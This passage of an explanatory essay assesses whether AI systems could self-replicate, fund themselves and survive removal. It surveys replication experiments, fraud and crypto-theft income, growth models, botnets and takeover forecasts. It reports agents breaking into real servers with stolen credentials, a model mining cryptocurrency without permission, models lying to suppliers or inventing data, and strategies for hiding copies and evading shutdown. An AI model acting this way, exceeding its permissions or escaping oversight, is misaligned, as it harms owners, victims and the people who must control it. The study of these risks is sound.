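One experiment tested only whether such devices could run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and used them together to run Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware reported that it produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short word or part of one, so a 100-word paragraph would take almost six minutes. No AI system copied anything in this experiment. The researchers divided the model among the boxes by hand, according to *Claude团队又搞事*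 (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

In another test, Qwen3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get an inference server working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to server processors and one of Google's specialised AI chips. A fixed script would most easily fail at this step, because it can't adapt to errors its author didn't foresee.

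However, Qwen installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. Because the two models are about the same size, much of the same hardware could probably have run Qwen too, but that is an inference. 华尔街见闻 also reports that passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If a replicating system kept such notes, later copies could replicate more easily than the first did, without any change to their weights.

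In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and directed the worm that installed Llama 3.1 8B on simulated Android devices. The worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices accepted connections without a login, so the agent didn't have to break in.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. These other models could ask a larger model for help, but couldn't make good use of it.

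The only models that could finish the job were therefore too big for the devices. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. This is compatible with Palisade's chain, in which a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself three times, because Palisade's machines had data-centre graphics processors and most of that model's individual attempts failed.

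Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They base this on how quickly small models have improved on a general index of AI capability, which may not track this particular skill. Even then, speed would remain a problem. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Qwen3.5 9B, running on television boxes, would take 28 to 51 hours to set up one inference server. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," the two researchers write in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*.

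### The step nobody has shown in the wild

The studies differ most in what the researchers arranged in advance and in which model ended up on the new machine.

| Study | What the researchers arranged | What the agent did alone | Model that reached the new machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Access to the computer | Copied and started itself | Its own | 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
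| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Access to the target | Copied, installed and started itself | Its own | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | A separate starting point for each task | Single components | No complete test | Better than even odds within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families |
| Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 | A named target with an easy flaw | Broke in and installed a model | Qwen3.5 122B | 81% |
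| Palisade, Qwen3.6 27B | Named targets with easy flaws | Broke in and copied itself | Its own | 33%, and one chain of four machines |
| Guan and colleagues, main test | A vulnerable network and a shared model | Found machines, broke in and launched agents | None | 20.4 of 33 machines |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test | Machines with graphics processors | Installed the model and launched an agent | Its own | 22 of 32 attempts |
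| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Devices without a login, and a server for GLM-5.2 | Spread and installed a model | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

No study has shown a model installing a working copy of itself on an outside computer that nobody had prepared for the purpose. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said in May 2026 that he knew of no such case, according to Futurism. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers in July, but nobody has shown that they put a copy of their model there. Qwen3.6 27B copied itself from machine to machine, but only among machines that Palisade had rented and made vulnerable.

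Open-weight models, then, largely have the skills the third premise requires. They can copy and restart themselves, unreliably but often enough to succeed if they can retry. It is still uncertain whether they could keep finding suitable machines and break into them without the owners noticing. No one has tested the premise for the strongest closed models, because in these experiments they never had their own weights to copy.

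An agent could rent a server instead of searching for a computer to break into. The provider would give it a login and a working graphics processor, so it would start in much the same position as the models in the Fudan tests. Those tests are therefore a fair guide to what a model could do with a rented server, though they were too easy to show that it could take over a stranger's computer.

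## Whether models can acquire money and computing power

The fourth premise of the replication argument is that a system can keep acquiring money or computing power for its copies. An agent can rent servers instead of breaking into them, but then its income has to cover its costs for as long as the copies run, and only what is left over can pay for new copies.

An agent could earn money by selling something, steal it, or receive it from people who want to help. It could spend the money on computers, or hijack them without paying. OpenAI's agents paid nothing for the servers they used at Hugging Face because they had pooled stolen credentials. Each route has its own obstacles. To sell something, an agent needs customers, and to commit fraud, it needs a bank to let the payment through. It has to keep paying for rented computers, and it loses hijacked ones once their owner notices and wipes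 them.

### A share of the email fraud market

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* estimated in 2024 that AI agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also argued that the agents could get hardware without being a person or company that can legally own property and sign contracts.

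The market figure is a little high by the latest official count. The FBI lists $3 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2025, and CyberScoop puts the total at almost $3.05 billion. Five per cent of that is about $152 million. The FBI counts only what victims report to it, so the worldwide market must be larger, but a 5% share would bring in $200 million only if the market reached $4 billion. Criminals also don't keep everything victims lose, because banks recover some transfers and the people who receive and pass on the money keep a share.

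It is harder to say whether a newcomer could win 5% of the market. According to Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025), victims filed 21,442 complaints in 2024 and lost close to $2.8 billion, or about $130,000 per complaint. At that average, a 5% share would take roughly 1,100 successful frauds a year, or three a day. Agents that can hold hundreds of conversations at once could easily write the emails, but collecting the money would be harder because most of it moves by wire transfer, which requires a bank account in somebody's name.

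AI's confirmed share of this market is still small. Trendflows, citing the law firm Alston & Bird, puts losses from cases with a confirmed AI link at just over $30 million in 2025, about 1% of the total. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote an email, so the real share is probably much higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports nearly $893 million in AI-linked losses across all types of fraud. But these figures cover any fraud in which AI played a part, including cases where human criminals supplied the bank accounts.

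A small system could survive on far less than 5%. If a graphics processor (GPU) rents for $1.50 an hour, the proceeds of one average fraud would pay for it for almost ten years. METR's estimate is therefore useful for judging how large a population of copies could grow, but it is little help in judging whether a few copies could cover their own expenses.

### A profitable year in simulation

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, set prices, and deal with late deliveries and demands for refunds.

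The best models are now good at making money in a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ended the simulated year with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Astra cost $810 to run for the year and Sol cost $104, so both would have covered their costs many times over if the customers had been real. The open-weight GLM-5.2 finished with $8,314. Its result matters more for the replication argument, because nobody can cut off a copy of GLM-5.2 by closing an account with its developer.

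Some of the models cheated. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price history to get a discount. Astra made the most money and never lied, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score.

A model's results in a simulated business can also depend on whether it knows the business is simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, Vending-Bench, and remembered details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model took this for a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. A model that believes the business is real might do better or worse, so a Vending-Bench ranking is weak evidence of any one model's business sense.

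### Losses in real shops

Models have found it harder to make money from real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. At first it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Newer models and better tools mostly eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

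Claudius still needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, and it couldn't buy anything without asking a human. It also remained easy to fool. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected to the job. An agent with its own money would meet strangers who try much harder to trick it, and it couldn't report fraud to the police.

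Andon Labs went further with Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. After five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running Luna's model had cost about as much. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

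The company's café in Stockholm was also not making a profit when Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reported on it in November. Its AI manager had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering nearly all food, so hungry customers left.

A self-replicating system would be much more likely to start an online business than a café, because an online business needs no premises or staff. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* test, Andon Labs gave three of the newest models five online businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The models chose what to sell, and all 15 businesses lost money.

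| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An earlier version of Astra had also come first in the simulated test, where customers arrive at the machine unprompted. In the real test, the models had to find customers, and every sale came from a Google advertisement.

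Claude may be better at making money than this result suggests. Fable 5.2's five businesses took in $698 and spent roughly $1,710. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while a typical human-run business manages about 4%. At that rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even, although this leaves out the cost of running the model and filling the extra orders. The test also lasted little more than three days, and few new businesses make a profit that fast. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, but an agent outside human control could ignore such a ban.

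In all of these experiments, people supplied the starting money, the bank accounts and a legal identity. The experiments therefore left out a large part of the problem, because a system acting alone would have to find substitutes for these.

### Stealing cryptocurrency in simulation

A model could get money without finding customers by stealing it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency by fixed rules, so a flaw in it can let an attacker take the money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested models on simulated copies of real contracts, so no real money was at risk.

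The researchers' best-known estimate is that three models could together have taken $4.6 million from smart contracts that thieves robbed in 2025, after the models' training data ended. But the researchers already knew that each contract had a flaw, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. A thief would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to have no flaw.

In October 2025, GPT-5 searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, enough to rent a GPU for six days at $1.50 an hour.

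Other people were also looking for such flaws. Four days after the test, a real attacker used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the other. An agent that relied on this kind of theft for income would earn nothing from a flaw that someone else got to first.

These figures are more than a year old. Over the year before them, the simulated takings from the 2025 contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months. The number of tokens needed for a successful attack also fell by 70% over four generations of Claude. Repeating the test with the models of late 2026 would probably show a better return per dollar, unless defenders have already used the same models to repair the easy flaws. However, the simulator gave each agent a million units of cryptocurrency to start with, and a newly launched agent might have almost nothing, even if it ran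 on a newer model.

### The self-funding loop

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how the pieces might fit together. An agent does paid work online, receives the money in its own cryptocurrency wallet, and spends it on computing power and tools. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server and starts a copy there, which does the same. The agent pays its own way when

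E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

*R* is its revenue over some period, such as a week, and E again stands for expected value. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside services, renting servers and storage, moving money, and redoing failed work. An agent that fails at half its jobs still has to pay the costs of all of them, while earning revenue from only half.

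Cryptocurrency matters here because banks check their customers' identities, while any person or software with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. Qu and colleagues point to services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and to a smaller number that sell cloud computing for it. This supports METR's claim that an agent without legal standing could get hardware. Cryptocurrency is less useful for earning income, since most customers want to pay by card or bank transfer.

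There is little documented evidence of agents earning enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. A GPU at $1.50 an hour costs $252 a week, so the agent would have fallen short if it had needed one full-time. At about $1 an hour, the running cost that the developer MiniMax reports for one of its models, it would have had about $32 left.

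A chatbot called Truth Terminal has done far better, at least on paper. It manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a BBC headline described it as a crypto millionaire. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually "meme coins", which have value only while people find them amusing enough to buy. This income is more like gifts than wages. Demand for meme coins might make one agent rich, but it is unlikely to support thousands of copies.

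Qu and colleagues accept that no agent yet does everything in their definition. Freelance work was an obvious source of income, but the best agent in a 2025 test completed only 2.5% of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Newer models would presumably do much better. Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything, because it can survive on one narrow line of work or on occasional profitable spells. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether any such agent will exist, but a growing population needs a line of work that stays profitable as more copies take it up.

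### Mining without permission

An agent can also make money directly from computing power by mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for newly issued coins. An agent in an Alibaba-linked project did this without permission. The project's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), introduces ROME, a model built to carry out long tasks with software tools.

The case is a real example of an agent using computing power in a way its operators had not approved. It is far from self-funding, which would also require the agent to keep control of the coins and spend them on its own operation. Mining is most profitable when someone else pays for the hardware and electricity, so an agent on a rented server would have less reason to try it than one on a company's research cluster.

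### The arithmetic of bought growth

Suppose each copy of a system needs one GPU at $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and takes in $48 a day. That leaves a surplus of $12. Suppose also that starting a new copy takes $1,080, the equivalent of 30 days' rent. The original needs 90 days to save that much. Then there are two copies, each saving $12 a day, and 90 days later there are four. In general,

doubling time = start-up cost ÷ (daily revenue − daily running cost).

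At this rate, one copy becomes 16 after about a year, 256 after two and 4,096 after three, if every copy keeps earning and none fails. The amounts behind this rate are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change | Daily surplus | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | 90 days |
| Revenue rises by a quarter, to $60 | $24 | 45 days |
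| Revenue falls by a quarter, to $36 | $0 | No growth |
| Rent falls to $1 an hour | $24 | 45 days |
| A human partner takes half the surplus | $6 | 180 days |

Growth depends on the small difference between a model's income and the price of its computing power, so a modest change in either can double the rate of growth or stop it. A 25% drop in revenue would end the expansion, though it would be only a mild setback for most businesses that could borrow or wait for a better month.

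Income and model size would limit how many copies could run. The 4,096 copies in the third year would together have to earn about $72 million a year, almost half of the $152 million that a 5% share of email fraud would bring. If all $152 million went on rent, it would pay for about 11,600 GPUs, each of which could run a copy of a small model. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so one copy needs more than a dozen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the same money would keep fewer than 1,000 copies running.

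An agent that rents its model through an API can start with much less money. Running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year cost $104, about the price of renting a GPU for three days. However, the agent then depends on the company that sells the access.

A system that hijacks computers doesn't have to pay rent. A copy on a stolen GPU could save all $48 a day, and would only have to break into another machine to add it. But the owner may notice the heat, the electricity bill or the slow response, and switch the machine off without warning. If a hijacked machine lasts 20 days on average, keeping ten running means capturing a new one with a suitable processor every other day. A system might instead rent a few dependable servers to hold its weights and money, and use hijacked machines for the work.

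### Identity checks, rivals and willing helpers

Identity checks hindered the models even when people had supplied most of the paperwork. In the test of 15 businesses, Microsoft blocked Claude's advertising account because it had no verification documents, according to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*. When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Fable 5.2 refused to make one up, but Gemini 4 Neon invented one twice. A simple form therefore stops only agents that won't lie, but requiring documents also stops many others. An agent can also look for a service with weaker checks, as Mythos 5 did when it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would leave agents with fewer such options.

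Fraud detection works even after money is stolen. Blockchains are public, so investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet. The Binance thieves have already lost almost half of their haul to freezes and interceptions. Smaller thefts attract less attention, and a system with modest needs might get by on many of them. But each theft gives a bank or an exchange another chance to recognise the pattern, and copies that all run the same model may leave similar traces.

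Earning money honestly poses a different problem, because companies will use the same models for the same work. Their agents have bank accounts, reputations and customer service departments, and don't have to hide. Competition tends to push prices down towards running costs, so an agent that also pays for concealment would be among the first to stop making a profit. In a small demonstration of competition's effect by Andon Labs, GPT-6 Sol's average final balance from running a simulated vending machine fell from $14,428 to $10,530 when it operated next to two rivals.

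An agent under economic pressure might take work that legitimate agents refuse. Qu and colleagues expect such pressure to push even agents with harmless goals towards spam, phishing and other crime. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has likewise pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

People who knowingly help an agent could remove many of these obstacles. Someone with a passport can open a bank account, pass a video check and rent a server, then let an agent use the account and the server. Qu and colleagues suggest that a developer might build a self-funding agent in return for a share of its profits, or release one as an experiment and abandon it. An agent with money could also hire strangers, who may not know or ask whom they are working for. Qu and colleagues mention a website, RentaHuman, through which agents already hire people for physical errands.

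Relying on human helpers makes an AI system easier to stop, because the helpers can empty the shared wallet and the police can question them. The system's risk of being stopped grows with the number of copies. A bank may not notice one account that an agent uses under a borrowed name, but its fraud department looks for several hundred accounts opened by the same few people.

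## Whether copies could survive and multiply

A system that can copy itself and cover its costs will still die out if people remove its copies faster than it makes new ones. The fifth premise of the replication argument is that people would not remove the copies fast enough. Nobody has observed a population of AI copies growing outside a laboratory, so the evidence comes from simple models, laboratory timings and the history of ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices run by criminals.

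### Copies made and copies lost

Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and copies disappear at a rate of *d* a day because owners wipe their machines, cloud companies close accounts or programs crash. An average copy then lasts 1/*d* days. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the population after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((*b* − *d*) × *t*),

where exp is the exponential function. The population grows only if *b* is larger than *d*, and in that case

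doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (*b* − *d*), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

A population that would double every five days if no copies disappeared has a *b* of 0.693 ÷ 5, or about 0.139, so each copy makes a new one every 7.2 days on average. The table shows what happens as copies become shorter-lived.

| Average life of a copy | New copies it makes in that time | Population |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | Doubles every 5 days |
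| 30 days | 4.2 | Doubles every 6.6 days |
| 10 days | 1.4 | Doubles every 18 days |
| 7 days | 0.97 | Halves every 164 days |
| 5 days | 0.69 | Halves every 11 days |

Removing copies after 30 days barely slows the growth, but the difference between 10 days and 7 decides whether the population grows at all.

These are averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when *b* is larger than *d*. In this model, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants disappear is *d*/*b*, which is 72% if copies last 10 days. If someone launches ten copies and their fates are independent, the chance that all the copies and their descendants will disappear is 4%.

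The Mirai botnet of 2016 gives some idea of realistic removal rates. NDTV reports that 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections ended at a steady rate, they lasted about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without. Our example population would halve every 17 days with quarantine and double every 16 days without it. However, restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory, so many of those infections probably ended by accident. An AI worm that saved its weights to permanent storage might last longer.

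### A limited pool of machines

No population can keep doubling once it runs short of machines. If only *K* machines are suitable, some of a copy's attempts will be wasted on machines that already have one. A standard way to include this is to multiply *b* by the share of machines that are still free. As long as *b* is larger than *d*, the population then settles at

*K* × (1 − *d*/*b*).

In the example, with 100,000 suitable machines and copies that last 10 days, the number of copies levels off at about 28,000. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, uses a model of the same form.

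The formula assumes that a copy can recapture a cleaned machine, as happens when an owner restarts a camera but keeps its factory password. If the owner fixes the weakness, the machine leaves the pool and *K* shrinks.

Shrinking the pool can also reduce *b*. Copies that search at random find targets half as often if half the vulnerable machines are gone. In the example, *b* would fall from 0.139 to 0.069, which is below the removal rate of 0.1, so the population would die out instead of settling at half its former size. A worm that learns to exploit new weaknesses has the opposite effect, because it adds machines to the pool.

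### 13,000 copies in 12 hours

Palisade Research built a public simulator that extrapolates from the success rates and copying times in its self-replication tests, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in the simulator's worst case, Anthropic's model Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this result an upper limit.

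Growing from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours means doubling about every 53 minutes. That is consistent with the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives. To stop this growth by removal alone, defenders would have to shut down the average copy within about 76 minutes. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

The simulator's assumption of unlimited targets affects the result most. At the same pace there would be 169 million copies after 24 hours and more than two trillion after 36, and the world has far fewer servers with suitable processors than that. The simulator also leaves out the time needed to find each target. If every copy needed a day to find one, the formula would give fewer than two copies after 12 hours.

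A less obvious assumption is that the copies are as skilled as the original. In the tests, Opus installed the open-weight Qwen3.5 122B, which is much worse than Opus at breaking in and copying itself. If Opus started a real outbreak this way, Qwen would have to continue it, so the spread would slow down after the first generation unless the copies could still call on Opus.

### A doubling time of days

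Zhou and Freeman's study of cheap home devices suggests much slower replication, with a doubling time of days, mainly because models run slowly on such hardware. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the larger of the two models they considered would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one inference server, compared with 28 to 51 hours for the smaller.

If every attempt succeeded and the other steps took no time, the smaller model would double its numbers in roughly 0.8 to 1.5 days and the larger in two to four days. Failed attempts and the search for targets would lengthen these times. If half the attempts failed, the doubling time would be twice as long.

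Slow growth can still produce a large population if nobody interferes. Doubling every five days turns one copy into 100,000 in about 12 weeks. But defenders would have days to respond instead of minutes, and the population would survive only if the average copy lasted longer than it took to make another. Palisade's estimate depends on the supply of targets. Zhou and Freeman's depends on hardware speed, so faster chips in home devices or more efficient small models would shorten it.

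### Conficker, Mirai and Kimwolf

Botnets have often lasted for years without any AI. The Windows worm Conficker appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of computers. A group of companies and researchers took over web addresses that the worm checked for instructions, which largely cut off the infected machines from whoever built it. But the group couldn't remove the worm from those machines, and hundreds of thousands still carried it years later.

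The Mirai malware spread through home routers and cameras. Michael Bailey and his colleagues found that it doubled every 75 minutes at first and peaked at about 600,000 devices. At the initial pace, it would have reached ten billion devices in under two days, but it ran out of devices it could infect. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code, so other criminals were running their own versions by then.

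Kimwolf, a more recent and larger botnet, had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Centrum.cz reports that many were cheap television boxes that relayed other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge.

These botnets lasted because most owners never noticed the infection or had no reason to deal with it, and an AI worm on the same devices would benefit from the same neglect. Defenders had more success against the people and servers controlling the botnets, but that approach would be much less useful against a worm that carried its own model. A computer infected with Conficker did little once it stopped receiving instructions, while an AI copy could keep choosing targets by itself.

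### Large and slow, but adaptable

Mirai's program was smaller than a typical photograph, while a model's weights take up at least several gigabytes. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth. A worm that sends its weights to many new machines creates a lot of unusual traffic, but if it spreads slowly enough to avoid attention, it makes fewer copies. Palisade notes that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so the traffic would be easier to spot in a home than in a data centre.

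An AI worm would be large, but it could adapt to devices its creator had never seen. Bailey says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to prepare a version for each type of processor. A model could take over that work. Bailey thinks this will "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without producing new kinds of attack, and does not find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling.

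Adaptability affects the model mostly through *K*. When a manufacturer repairs the flaw that a conventional worm uses, the worm's pool of targets shrinks until somebody rewrites the worm. Guan and colleagues showed that an AI worm could read about new flaws and use them, so its pool could fill up again without human help. The effect on *b* is less certain, because an AI worm has to spend time working out each attack, while a scripted worm runs one already written.

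Splitting a model among several weak devices makes each copy more fragile. Zhou and Freeman needed 15 television boxes to run Gemma 4. If each box stays infected for 150 days on average and the copy fails when it loses any one of them, the copy lasts only 10 days on average. Spare boxes could prevent this, but the copy would then need more machines and have to detect and repair each loss.

A large network of such boxes would also have little computing power for its size. Anthropic estimates that a network about the size of Kimwolf could hold some 133,000 copies, whose combined output would match at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Centrum.cz. At the prices Palisade quotes, anyone could rent 40 H100s for $100 to $160 an hour, though they would be far easier to shut down than the botnet.

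An attacker could also have a model write a small, fast worm that doesn't contain the model itself. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes a worm that researchers at the firm Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A few models on good servers could keep improving such a worm as defenders responded. This would combine much of Mirai's speed with a model's adaptability, but defenders could stop the improvements by finding those servers.

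### Amodei's warning

The best-known forecast of an AI botnet comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay, published in September, calls for slower development of AI. Amodei starts from the attack on Hugging Face and considers a swarm of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a persistent botnet to seize control of "the entire internet", at a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He is describing what a swarm could do by about September 2027 and does not predict that one will do it.

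The essay gives no growth rate and doesn't explain where the swarm would get its hardware. It also discusses persistence, scale and damage together, though each requires different evidence.

Persistence has the most support. A population of copies persists if new copies appear at least as fast as old ones disappear, even if there are only a few hundred in places nobody checks. Ordinary botnets have done this with far less sophisticated software. Zhou and Freeman advise preparing for a world in which slow AI replicators "are here to stay". The main doubt is whether a model small enough to run on badly defended devices will be capable enough to maintain itself there. In 2025, AISI found that the best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to keep access to it.

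Spreading at scale also requires many machines. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible and would be expensive, because the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, said an ordinary botnet costs little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. He said this dependence gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over botnets. Companies can cut off a swarm that uses their commercial models, and running one on open-weight models still costs money for computing.

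Lee's argument is strong against a swarm that rents its hardware. A swarm that hijacks hardware avoids the rent, but suitable machines are either scarce or, like the television boxes, very slow. Hardware will limit swarms less as capable models get smaller.

Damage depends less on the number of copies than on what they can access. In 2016, Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and knocked Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites offline for many users. It flooded Dyn with traffic, which takes many devices but no intelligence. Engadget reports that Sony, whose PlayStation Network was the intended target, estimated its lost revenue at about $2.7 million. The total cost was certainly higher, but nothing suggests it came near hundreds of billions of dollars.

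A small number of agents in the right place could do more harm than that. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough to have a worldwide effect. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) describes how a security company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. That failure involved no botnet, and an attack through a software provider wouldn't need a persistent one either, so the potential for such damage does little to support the rest of Amodei's forecast.

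Other replies ranged from dismissal to partial agreement. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said that people who predict one rarely show how it would become real. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accused Amodei of exaggerating. Jessica Ji, a researcher at CSET, described the risk as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

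The people who study replication most closely disagree more about its consequences than its timing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that summer 2027 seemed more likely than late 2026, the date Zhou and Freeman gave. Bailey also expects self-replicating models to appear, but considers it "a completely open question" whether they will have the effects Anthropic describes.

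A small, persistent AI botnet by September 2027 is therefore plausible, especially if somebody launches one deliberately. Control of the entire internet is much less plausible, because agents would have to break into well-defended systems of every kind and stay there while the owners, who can use AI agents too, try to remove them. Rogue agents running open-weight models would usually face defenders with access to better closed models.

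### Could anyone shut it down?

Palisade argues that an agent that spreads by itself can't be contained at a single point, because people would have to disable every copy. The Decoder reports that Palisade also expects legal trouble, since an agent can move between countries as easily as between machines in the same region, while the authorities need each country's cooperation. In its 2024 threat model, METR likewise considers it impractical to shut down copies that hide successfully. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that even within a company, a powerful system may run across many computers and have no single off switch.

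However, defenders can make the population decline without finding every copy at once, if they shorten the average copy's life enough to push *d* above *b*.

The decline could take months or years. In the five-day example, 100,000 copies that last an average of seven days would take about seven and a half years to shrink to one. With the 5.5-day average from the Mirai quarantine, it would take about nine months. Meanwhile, the copies would continue to do harm and could find better hiding places.

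An average removal rate can also hide places where the rate is much lower. Suppose one country's internet providers quarantine infected homes and another's do nothing. Copies could die out in the first country but survive in the second and keep spreading back across the border. METR's concern about hidden copies is similar. A copy that rents a server and looks like an ordinary customer might last for years. But it would need a steady income, and spreading aggressively would make it easier to find.

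Some distributed systems also have more weak points than their design suggests. Guan and colleagues write that their worm has "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation", because it spreads its reasoning across infected machines. But if defenders found and isolated the few machines with graphics processors, the rest could not plan new attacks until the worm captured another powerful machine.

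Researchers at RAND have considered what a government could do if ordinary measures failed. In a 2025 paper, RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three ways for the United States to act alone, at short notice and worldwide against a rogue AI:

- setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse
- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one.

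Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports the paper's conclusion that none of these options is reliable and that each could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The pulse would destroy equipment that hospitals and power companies need. The internet has no single off switch, and its networks can route traffic around failures. A shutdown would also stop defenders from sending out repairs. A specialised AI that spread to hunt other AI systems might itself be hard to control.

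RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because other countries' reactions would depend on it. A government would also need to know this before choosing its own response, since negotiation or the threat of retaliation could work only against a state. But a botnet that a hostile state controls and one that nobody controls could look identical from a victim's network.

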